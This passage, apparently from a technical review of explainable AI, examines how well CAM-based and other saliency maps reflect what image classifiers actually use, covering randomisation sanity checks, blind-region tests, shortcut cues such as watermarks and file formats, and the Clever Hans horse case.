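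The assumption is often reasonable for ordinary photographs, but networks also use an object's surroundings. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) object to box measures for this reason in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. Wang and colleagues themselves observe that Score-CAM can locate objects well even when the model classifies badly, which suggests that the location depends on the activation maps as well as the model's decision.

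A method can also do well on the box measure but worse on tests that involve the model's output. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) compared a new method with three CAM methods on photographs of birds and pets. Score-CAM's maps overlapped best with the animals' outlines, but the new method had better insertion and deletion scores. The paper's explanation is that a few distinctive parts of an animal can be enough for the decision, so a map of what the network uses need not cover the whole animal.

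### Randomising the model

A map that outlined whatever was in the picture could do well on the box measure without depending on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks to catch such maps.

The first test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the image. Adebayo and colleagues did this in 17 steps to Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, until nothing it had learned was left. If the map still looks the same at that point, it can't have depended on what the network learned.

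The second check shuffles the training labels so that they are unrelated to the images. A large network can memorise such labels, and Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks until they got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. On new images, the networks were no more accurate than chance. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with maps from networks trained on the true labels. They ran this check only on two sets of small, simple images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing.

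Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed the first check. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's, also failed it. Both methods' maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. On the second check, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed visibly but still highlighted plausible parts of the digits. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks.

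In maps from Integrated Gradients and from the product of gradient and input, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, attribute the lasting outline to multiplying by the input, which copies the picture's structure into the map whatever the weights are.

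Grad-CAM's pass isn't clear-cut either. Adebayo and colleagues also computed the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues' study predates Score-CAM, but Wang and colleagues later ran the first check and concluded that Score-CAM, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ all pass. Their evidence is a figure with example maps that change as more layers become random. They give no similarity score, and they didn't run the check with shuffled labels.

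The details of the software could change the result. VGG-16 has three layers of weights after its last convolutional layer. Randomising only those three leaves every activation map unchanged, so a Score-CAM map can change only through the weights given to the channels. If the software computes these channel weights by applying a softmax over channels to class probabilities, they can't differ much, so the map would probably change little until the randomisation reached the convolutional layers. If the software uses logits instead, the map could change more. An auditor would need to repeat the check with the same software and class score that the audit uses.

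### Why a pass proves little

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the first check as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. A map that doesn't depend on the weights can't be used to tell a model that uses a shortcut from one that doesn't. But a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about what the model uses. For example, a program could add up all the weights of a network, use the total as a random seed and draw a map of pure noise. It would pass the check because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed.

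Binder, Weber and colleagues proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that maps of random noise get close to the best possible result when SSIM is the measure of change. This gives noisy methods, such as the plain gradient, an advantage. A method can also pass after a fairly small fix. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) takes into account the gradients of all classes instead of just one, which was enough for two existing methods, including the product of gradient and input, to pass. The inventors said the fix only "possibly" improved the maps.

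Failing the test is also less conclusive than it first appeared. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' choice of images confounded the result. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. Similar maps would then be correct for both networks and would not be evidence of a flaw in the saliency method.

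To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of what is visible. One task placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. The maps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while the maps for a random network highlighted both pictures. This held for the plain gradient and for Guided Backpropagation, the method that had failed the original check. They tested only these two methods and judged the maps by eye. They concluded that the check may be "too weak a necessary condition" to separate good methods from bad ones.

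Binder and colleagues found a different reason why a faithful map might not change when layers are randomised. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layers on top of them can respond to it either, whether those layers are trained or random. A faithful map should leave the lake dark in both cases. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, so the model had changed less than one might expect. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did poorly on the randomisation check. But when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, it did much better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

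In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji also doubt that anyone can predict how a map should change when a network's weights become random. They instead used versions of the network saved during training, and expected the map to change when the prediction did. They also checked that the map stays the same under harmless changes, such as flipping the image, and combined the two checks into one score. Grad-CAM had the best combined score in most of their experiments, but they didn't test Score-CAM.

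### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows what the correct map is, which is a problem for all of these tests. Some researchers have therefore built images or networks for which they know the correct map, at least in part.

Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six kinds of shape appeared on the same range of backgrounds, so the background couldn't help a network classify them. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on new images. The researchers took the outline of the shape as the correct map and compared it with the maps of ten methods, including Score-CAM. They then checked which of the usual measures gave good scores to the most correct maps. Of the measures they tested, average drop correlated most weakly with correctness. It also came last on FunnyBirds, a set of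 artificial birds from which researchers can remove single body parts.

Their own measure, ARCC, replaces average drop with ROAD in Poppi and colleagues' combined score. It had the strongest correlation with correctness on the shapes and was about level with ROAD on the birds. When they applied ARCC to 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Score-CAM scored best of the ten methods on one network, Swin-Tiny, at 0.41. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.37, while LayerCAM, which gives each grid cell its own weight, scored 0.52. But these maps came from an early layer, where CAM methods are usually noisy, so the ranking may not hold for the last layer, which auditors normally use. The correct answers are also only approximate, because a network might recognise a triangle by a single corner, and a faithful map would then cover much less than the whole shape.

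Rao and colleagues controlled the network instead of the image. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid and changed the network so that each photograph had its own separate output. The score for the top left photograph couldn't depend on the other three, so any value a map placed on them had to be wrong. As a trap, they put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right corner. For example, both corners might show dogs of the same breed, but the second dog had no effect on the first dog's score.

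They tested five CAM methods on two networks: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM, Score-CAM and LayerCAM. At the last convolutional layer, all except LayerCAM also highlighted the second dog. This happens because those four methods share a formula that gives each channel one weight for the whole image. If a channel responds to fur and gets a high weight because of the first dog, the map highlights fur wherever it appears. Score-CAM's way of choosing the weights can't prevent this, because no single weight can be right for both corners.

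The same could happen on an X-ray. Suppose a channel responds to metal, and the image shows both a pacemaker and a metal tag in the corner. If the network's later layers use the channel's activation only in the corner, a Score-CAM map may still highlight both objects, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the pacemaker matters. An ordinary network that averages each activation map over all positions uses the activation from both objects, so highlighting both could be correct for that network. Rao and colleagues' test can prove that a map is wrong outside the correct photograph, but it can't show whether the map highlights the right parts within it.

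## When does the map part from what the model uses?

A saliency map can highlight a region that has no influence on the output or fail to reveal a cue that decides the output. Rao and colleagues' grid of four photographs produced the first kind of error, but an auditor is unlikely to encounter a network with a separate output for each quarter of the image. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) looked for the same error in a network much closer to an ordinary one.

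### A network that is blind to the bottom of the image

The model is a VGG-16 without its last pooling step, which leaves the last convolutional layer with a grid of 14 by 14 cells. All the weights connecting the lowest nine rows of cells to the rest of the network were fixed at zero throughout training, so only the top five rows can affect the class scores. But each cell responds to a large area of the image, and those in the fifth row respond to pixels as far down as row 170. The model therefore cannot use the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image.

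The network's first choice was still correct for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block. The drop in accuracy was probably small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject near the centre.

The researchers made two test sets, each with one image for each of 100 kinds of animal. In the first set, the top 170 rows of each image come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same kind of animal. For the second, an image generator drew one animal stacked on top of another, and the researchers cropped the pictures so that one animal lay mostly in the blind region. Any value that a map places on the bottom 54 rows is an error.

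To measure the error, they squared every value in the map, added up the squares in the blind region and took the square root. They then divided this by the same quantity for the whole map. Multiplied by 100, the averages were:

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
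| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These scores are the square root of the share of squared map values in the blind region, so they differ from ordinary map shares. A map with the same value everywhere would have 24% of its values in that region but would score 49. An image that scores 20 has 4% of its squared values there, a sixth of what a uniform map would have. Its ordinary map share could be larger, since squaring shrinks faint values relative to strong ones. Score-CAM therefore mostly avoided the blind region but still gave it some weight. Only Eigen-CAM, which ignores the class score and uses the activations alone, scored worse than a uniform map would.

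Score-CAM leads Grad-CAM by about 3 points, while the scores of individual images varied with a standard deviation of 10 points or more. The results also all come from a single trained network, so the order of the methods in the middle of the table may not hold for other networks. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, a 2025 summary, gives the same numbers.

### One weight for both halves

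As with the errors in Rao and colleagues' grid, the cause is that each channel has one weight for the whole image. A small example shows how this affects the methods differently. Suppose a layer has two channels, each with a 2 by 2 grid of cells. Channel A has an activation of 3 in each of its two left cells, channel B has an activation of 4 in its bottom right cell, and all other activations are 0. The rest of the network multiplies the top two cells of each channel by 2, ignores the bottom two and adds up the results. The logit is 6, all from the top left cell.

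Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients, which are 2, 2, 0 and 0 for both channels. Channels A and B therefore both get a weight of 1, even though channel B is active only where the network ignores it. For Score-CAM, channel A's mask reveals the left half of the image and gives a logit of 6, while channel B's mask reveals only the bottom right and gives a logit of 0. After the softmax over channels, the weights are 0.998 for A and 0.002 for B.

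| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Map share in the ignored half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution to the logit | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 70% |
| Score-CAM with logits | 2.99 | 0 | 2.99 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Score-CAM with probabilities of 1 and 0 | 2.19 | 0 | 2.19 | 1.08 | 60% |

Score-CAM with logits almost eliminates channel B, because B's mask reveals nothing that the network uses. This may be why Score-CAM did slightly better than Grad-CAM in the experiment. Score-CAM can't correct channel A, because it gives the channel's activation in the bottom left the same weight as the one in the top left. If the software uses probabilities instead of logits, channel B keeps at least 27% of the weight, however useless it is.

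A version of Score-CAM with a softmax over channels gives every channel a positive weight, so in most networks its map can't leave any active part of the image completely blank.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved a related result for Grad-CAM in untrained networks. Their theorem covers a network with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every cell of every channel. The weights for the bottom half of the grid are zero, and all the others are drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on 0. If the convolutional layer has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero wherever the image is not completely black, including the half the network ignores. The guaranteed minimum rises with the number of filters and the image's brightness at that position.

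The theorem is weaker than it may sound. With random weights centred on 0, Grad-CAM's weighted sum at a given position is as likely to be negative as positive, and the ReLU sets negative sums to 0. The map's average value there over many random networks is positive, but the map would be blank at that position for about half of them. The theorem also guarantees nothing about trained networks, so the experiment with the modified VGG-16 matters more for an audit.

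### What HiResCAM fixes and what it gives up

HiResCAM keeps a separate weight for each cell. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, define its value in cell (i, j) as:

the sum over all channels k of ∂Y/∂Aₖ(i, j) × Aₖ(i, j)

Unlike Grad-CAM, HiResCAM doesn't average a channel's gradients before multiplying them by the activations. In the example above, its map would be 6 in the top left and 0 elsewhere, which is correct.

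If a network has a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer, the logit is a sum of weights times activations, plus a constant. The gradient for each cell is that cell's weight. HiResCAM's cells therefore add up to the logit, apart from the constant, and a cell that the network doesn't use gets exactly 0.

Many common networks, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, average each activation map before their only fully connected layer. Averaging gives every cell in a channel the same weight, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same saliency map at the last convolutional layer. An auditor who applies Grad-CAM to that layer of a ResNet-50 therefore avoids the blind region problem. Score-CAM isn't equivalent to these methods, because its weights come from masked images.

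Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the cells' true contributions for all 20 kinds of object they tested. HiResCAM's difference was 0 only because HiResCAM computes those contributions. In their chest CT examples, which used the same network and scans for both methods, Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

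People may still prefer the less faithful map. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps and judged Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, smoother and more focused on the object for most kinds of object. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the objects' outlines (31.8% versus 29.1% on the ResNet, and 29.4% versus 28.9% on the DenseNet).

HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't extend to networks with several fully connected layers. The modified VGG-16 has three such layers. HiResCAM scored 0 on it because the gradient of a disconnected cell is always 0, but the guarantee doesn't cover the values HiResCAM gave to the connected cells.

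The guarantee also applies to cells rather than pixels. In the modified VGG-16, HiResCAM left everything below pixel row 88 blank, which is 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% has no influence on the output. The pixels in between affect the class scores through the upper cells, so a tag there could change the model's output while the map stayed blank over it.

### Cues that cover the whole image

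Some cues affect the whole image. Suppose the invented hospital group's sickest patients have their X-rays taken on a machine that makes the whole image slightly brighter. The network averages its activation maps, so an ordinary CAM divides the logit correctly among the cells. Brightness adds 2.0 to each of the 49 cells, and signs of disease in the lungs add another 0.5 to ten of them. Brightness then accounts for 98 of the total of 103, or 95%. But if the display software subtracts the map's lowest value, it removes 2.0 from every cell and leaves a highlight only over the lungs. Without the subtraction, the map would be almost uniform, and the auditor couldn't tell from it whether the cue was brightness, blur or something else.

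Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested maps on such cues. They took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and replaced the labels with random ones, so that the birds no longer predicted the label. Then, in one class only, they altered part of each image by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its hue, or adding pixel noise or a watermark. A network with almost perfect accuracy on new images must have used the alteration, so almost all of a faithful map's value should fall in the altered region.

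They trained 100 networks, and 70% of them were more than 95% accurate. They then tested five saliency methods on these:

- the plain gradient
- SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image
- Grad-CAM
- LIME, which masks random regions and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores
- SHAP, which averages a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions

None of the five methods consistently put nearly all of its value in the right region. SHAP did best, averaging 69%, but the region covered 40% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have scored 40%. Performance also depended strongly on the kind of alteration. The networks were ResNet-34s, which average their activation maps, so the one-weight problem can't explain Grad-CAM's failures if the maps came from the last convolutional layer. Zhou and colleagues didn't test Score-CAM.

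In another experiment, they varied how visible the alteration was, for example by changing the watermark's font size. Only SHAP's results for watermarks followed a consistent trend, with more of the map on the watermark as it became easier to see. This trend is of limited help to an auditor, who needs the map most for cues that people overlook.

Even a perfect score in these tests would show only where the cue was, because a blur and a shift in hue over the same part of the image could produce the same red patch. In later experiments with planted cues, Adebayo and colleagues included a blurred background, and Clark and colleagues included a difference in lightness.

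### Frequencies and file formats

A computer can represent any image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad, gradual ones (low frequencies) to fine ripples (high frequencies). Each wave runs across the whole image, so a network that relies on certain frequencies is using a feature that has no particular location.

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (not the group that invented Score-CAM) looked for such shortcuts without heat maps. They trained networks on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from the test images and recorded how much the network's error grew. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies whose removal increased the error most.

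The networks still recognised container ships and Siamese cats from these stripped-down images. When the researchers kept the same frequencies in images of other classes, the networks tended to classify those as container ships or Siamese cats. The second result suggests that the networks treated the frequencies themselves as the sign of the class. Depending on the class, the frequencies corresponded to a texture, a shape or a colour.

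A 2025 follow-up, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* by Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, found frequency shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on the full ImageNet, mostly related to texture. Networks that used these shortcuts could do well on unfamiliar test images that kept the textures, but the shortcuts hurt their performance on artistic renditions. So good results on a new dataset don't rule out this kind of shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, point out that people may be unable to see such patterns, in which case an auditor would learn nothing from a red patch over them.

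File compression leaves similar traces. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find AI-generated photographs among product reviews. All the real photographs were WebP files, and all the generated ones were JPEG files. The detector scored 0.9999 for area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.09 on their data. Converting the generated test images to WebP lowered the score to 0.7254. Most of the apparent success had come from the file format, which a saliency map cannot outline as an object because its traces are spread across the whole image.

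They then corrected the training data and tested 17 maps on a new detector. A map passed if deleting the region it highlighted lowered the detector's score clearly more than deleting a random region did. Twelve maps passed on photographs that an AI tool had edited in one place, but only eight passed on fully generated images. This fits the idea that maps do worse when the evidence is spread out, although the two sets of images also differ in other ways. No gradient-based CAM method did better than random on either set, though this may not apply to Score-CAM.

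### Shortcuts on the object itself

A shortcut can be a property of the right object, so a map over that object does not rule one out, though it usually reassures people. Google PAIR's classifier, for example, used an animal's colour. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) studied a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a shortcut for the label. They made heat maps of the most active features near the end of a convolutional network. The maps highlighted the hair, forehead and eyes, and none of them made the gender shortcut obvious.

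Müller and colleagues found the shortcut with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. A person can work out what each number stands for by changing one at a time and looking at the reconstructions.

In photographs of lemons, one of the numbers stood for the zoom level, and the close-ups tended to show bad lemons. The heat maps for these photographs highlighted brown patches on the bad lemons and the background around the good ones. Someone who saw the background highlighted might suspect the colour of the table before thinking of zoom. In a set of chest X-rays, one number stood for the patient's position, because patients with COVID-19 appeared closer to the scanner.

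This method finds cues in the data but doesn't test whether a particular classifier relies on them. The portrait classifier may therefore have relied on gender less than the correlation suggests. If so, the maps missed less than they seem to have.

Several cues can also occupy the same pixels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a background's texture and a colour cast over the whole picture. A heat map has only one value for each position, so it can't separate two cues in the same place. The study suggests computing importance scores in a deeper layer, where different channels may respond to different cues, and grouping the images by those scores.

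Channels don't always separate cues either. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognise skin cancer from photographs in which almost half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch next to the lesion. The network recognised 57% of malignant cases without a patch, but only 37% after the researchers inserted one into the same photographs.

They then made a Grad-CAM map for each channel of the last layer and switched off the channels whose highlights fell mainly (over 70%) on the patch. The two figures became 59% and 40%, so the patch still lowered the network's performance by 19 percentage points, compared with 20 before. Either almost all of the network's reliance on the patch came from channels whose maps did not point clearly at it, or those channels took over when the others were switched off. Some of the remaining channels highlighted the patch in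 some images and the lesion in others.

### Cues that are missing

A model can also use the absence of a mark as evidence. Suppose a network's pneumonia logit is −2 by default and rises by 5 if there is a metal tag. For a patient without a tag, the logit is −2, all of it from the constant term. CAM methods divide up activations and cannot assign a constant to any part of the image, so the map has nothing to highlight. Software then stretches any faint values that remain over the full range of colours, so a nearly empty map can show a bright red spot.

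In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the maps often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks checked for the watermark and defaulted to the other answer when they didn't detect it. Masking methods have a further disadvantage because they can hide a watermark but can't add a missing one. Score-CAM shares this limitation, since its masks only remove parts of the image.

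Even a correct map can also be confusing when the model relies on the absence of a feature. Zhou and colleagues describe a dataset in which positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model could label an image negative because the top has no watermark. A faithful map would then highlight the empty strip at the top and not the watermark at the bottom, and an auditor would probably dismiss it as a false alarm.

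### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose the X-rays of the sickest patients have both a metal tag in the upper left corner and a date stamp in the lower right. One model needs only one of the two to give a high pneumonia score, and another needs both:

| Cues in the image | Score if either is enough | Score if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tag and stamp | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Tag only | 0.90 | 0.20 |
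| Stamp only | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the first model, painting over either the tag or the date stamp alone does not change the score, but painting over both lowers it from 0.90 to 0.20. Either cue is enough to keep the score high in this image, so an auditor who paints over only one at a time could wrongly conclude that the model uses neither. If a new hospital uses tags but no date stamps, the tag alone will decide the output.

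Methods that reveal one region at a time get the opposite results. Revealing either cue raises the first model's score by 0.70 but doesn't raise the second model's. Score-CAM works mostly by revealing regions, so it is more likely than simple masking to highlight the cues when either is enough, and less likely when the model needs both.

SHAP averages the two approaches. In the first model, the tag raises the score by 0.70 when added before the stamp and by 0 when added after it, which averages to 0.35. In the second, it raises the score by 0 when added before the stamp and by 0.70 when added after it, which also averages to 0.35. The stamp gets 0.35 in both models too, so their maps are identical, even though removing the tags would leave the first model's scores unchanged and lower the second's by 0.70.

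Redundant cues also distort the deletion test. Zhou and colleagues note that when either of two features is enough on its own, whichever one the test removes first looks useless. A map that correctly ranks the tag and the stamp highest would be rated lower because the model's score doesn't fall when the first of them is removed. The search for frequency shortcuts has the same weakness because it removes one frequency at a time.

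It isn't obvious what a correct map should show in such a case. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) distinguish between the smallest set of inputs that is enough for the answer and the set of all inputs that carry relevant information. A map that highlights only the tag would be correct in the first sense but incomplete in the second. They tested saliency methods on small artificial datasets labeled by simple AND and OR rules, so they knew which inputs mattered. Every method missed necessary information in some cases. Their data were sequences of symbols, not images, but saliency maps for images have the same problem because they also give each input a single score.

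Real photographs contain redundant cues as well. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a set of dog and bird pictures in which the background perfectly predicted the animal. They found that a network could classify the pictures accurately from the background alone, the animal alone or both together, although the set's creators had assumed that a network trained on it would use only the background. Hiding the background might barely change the score, and a map based on that test would then give the background little importance.

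Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend scoring pairs of inputs, which would distinguish the two models in the table. Scoring larger groups quickly requires more computation, since a 7 by 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells and 18,424 groups of three. Even hiding each group of three in turn would probably not reveal the hospital cue in Zech and colleagues' X-rays, because most of the 49 cells were each enough to identify the hospital.

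## Does a highlighted cue show that the model learned to rely on it?

The best-known case of a saliency map exposing a shortcut involves photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers that both did very well on horses. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes an image through statistics of small patches.

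The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and works backwards through the model, dividing each unit's share of the score among its inputs according to their contributions. The pixel values therefore add up to the score. On a picture of a horse and rider, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that the tags were distinctive of horse pictures.

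Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures. This significantly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision and left the network's almost unchanged. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". They called relying on the tag a Clever Hans strategy, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that the horse was relying on the questioners' facial expressions.

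The case became a standard argument for saliency maps, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) still lists it among the popular examples. Many people concluded from it that if a map highlights a suspicious cue, the model has learned to use that cue. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that, in the extreme case, a single test image can be enough to detect such misbehaviour. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a VGG-16 trained on the same photographs and treats a highlighted watermark as confirmation of the Clever Hans effect.

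Researchers have drawn the same inference using other methods. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019), a network wrongly classified a skin lesion as a harmless mole with 0.996 confidence. Grad-CAM and SHAP maps highlighted the dark corners of the photograph, and the study concluded that the network had learned to use those corners.

But Lapuschkin and colleagues had more evidence than a map. They used the map to decide what to change in the images, and adding the tag moved the model's answer to "horse" in particular, which a random disturbance would be unlikely to do.

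### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues tested how much the map is worth by itself. They made three versions of a set of 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, by adding a light, translucent logo near the top:

- Confounded: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- Balanced: half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- Clean: no photograph had it.

They trained 25 networks on each version. The confounded networks learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.923 to 0.790 on balanced photographs and to 0.863 on clean ones. The balanced networks scored between 0.886 and 0.892 on all three kinds of test set. If saliency maps reflect what a network has learned, the two groups' maps should look different.

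Clark and colleagues made maps with two versions of LRP and three other methods. Deconvolution passes the class score back through the network and drops negative values on the way. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies them by the difference between the two images. Gradient SHAP is similar but uses random points along the path. For comparison, they also ran an edge filter, which doesn't use a model. It multiplies each pixel by −4 and adds its four neighbours, so the result is 0 in a uniform area and large at an edge.

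Their measure is the relative importance on the watermark (RIW):

RIW = average importance of a pixel in the watermark / average importance of a pixel in the whole image

The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%. An RIW of 1 therefore means 12% of the map's total value falls on the watermark, and an RIW of 2 means 24%.

Each test photograph came in two copies, one with the watermark and one without. For the copies with it, the average RIW over cats and dogs was:

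| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

For the copies without the watermark, the same pixels had an RIW between 1.0 and 1.2 regardless of the training. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied between photographs.

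All five methods gave the watermark more importance in the networks that had never seen one in training than in either of the other two groups. An auditor who ranked the three groups by RIW would suspect the clean networks first, although only the confounded ones had learned the shortcut.

Clark and colleagues also found that, across all three groups of networks, the presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method. Whether the training data were confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. They concluded that the maps mostly reflect how much a feature stands out in the image.

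The 2% to 3% figure understates how informative the maps are, because it pools photographs with and without the watermark. The large difference between those two groups adds to the total variation, so training explains a smaller share of it. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard errors suggests that, among watermarked photographs alone, confounded versus balanced training explains about 10% to 20% of the variation. That difference is real, but far too small for an auditor to tell from a single map how the model was trained.

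### What the edge filter shows

For the balanced networks, most methods have an RIW close to the edge filter's 1.7. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* similarly calls Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM "essentially edge detectors", after both failed the randomisation check.

A map that resembles an edge filter's output can still be right, since a network that recognises animals by shape has to use edges. Yona and Greenfeld raised much the same objection to randomisation checks on pictures of digits. The objection is weaker here because Clark and colleagues compared maps of the same photograph across networks that had learned different things about the watermark.

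The original horse case is also some evidence that maps don't only reflect what stands out. The tag had sharp edges for both models, yet the neural network's LRP map did not highlight it. However, the network and the Fisher vector classifier differed in far more than their reliance on the tag, so it is hard to say why their maps differed.

### Inverted colours and changed lightness

The watermark could have stood out because of its edges, its brightness, or both. To separate these effects, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 stood for the brightest and 1 for the darkest. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. The absolute value of the edge filter's output was also unchanged.

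Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked pixels less importance than the same pixels had without the watermark. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced networks but showed no clear shift for the clean ones. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermarked pixels more importance, so they seem to respond mainly to edges.

The reversal probably happens because Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's distance from a baseline value, which is 0 by default. In the usual encoding 0 is black, so a light watermark is far from the baseline, but in the inverted encoding 0 is white, so the same watermark is close to it. Each map can be right relative to its own blank image, but two auditors who used different encodings could come to opposite conclusions about the same watermark.

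Score-CAM doesn't multiply its map by the image. But its masks fill the hidden areas with a fixed colour, so a tag's brightness relative to that colour could still affect the channel weights.

The lightness experiment used 15,000 photographs of animals and 15,000 of vehicles. In the confounded version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. Networks trained on the confounded version learned the shortcut more thoroughly than in the watermark experiment, with an AUC of 0.968 on confounded images and 0.643 on balanced ones.

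The images were stored as hue, lightness and saturation, so the methods could assign importance to lightness separately. Dark and bright pictures were equally informative in the confounded data, so an accurate map should have given lightness similar importance in both. Four of the five methods instead gave it more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, whatever the network had learned. The fifth, deconvolution, correctly gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures than in unaltered ones, and did so only for the confounded networks.

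CAM methods can't take this test, because they produce one value for each position and none for hue, lightness or saturation.

### Some of the importance may be real

Part of the clean networks' high RIW may reflect real sensitivity to watermarks. Watermarks lowered these networks' AUC, most of all when the watermarks were mainly on dogs. The balanced networks were barely affected, and their RIW was lower. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Clark and colleagues don't interpret the result this way.

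The explanation can't fully account for the results, because the confounded networks lost far more AUC than the clean ones when the watermark stopped predicting the label, yet had lower RIW. AUC is also an indirect measure of reliance. If a watermark raised every photograph's "dog" score by the same amount, adding it to every photograph would not change the AUC. A better test would use the paired copies of each photograph to compare the change in the output with the change in the map.

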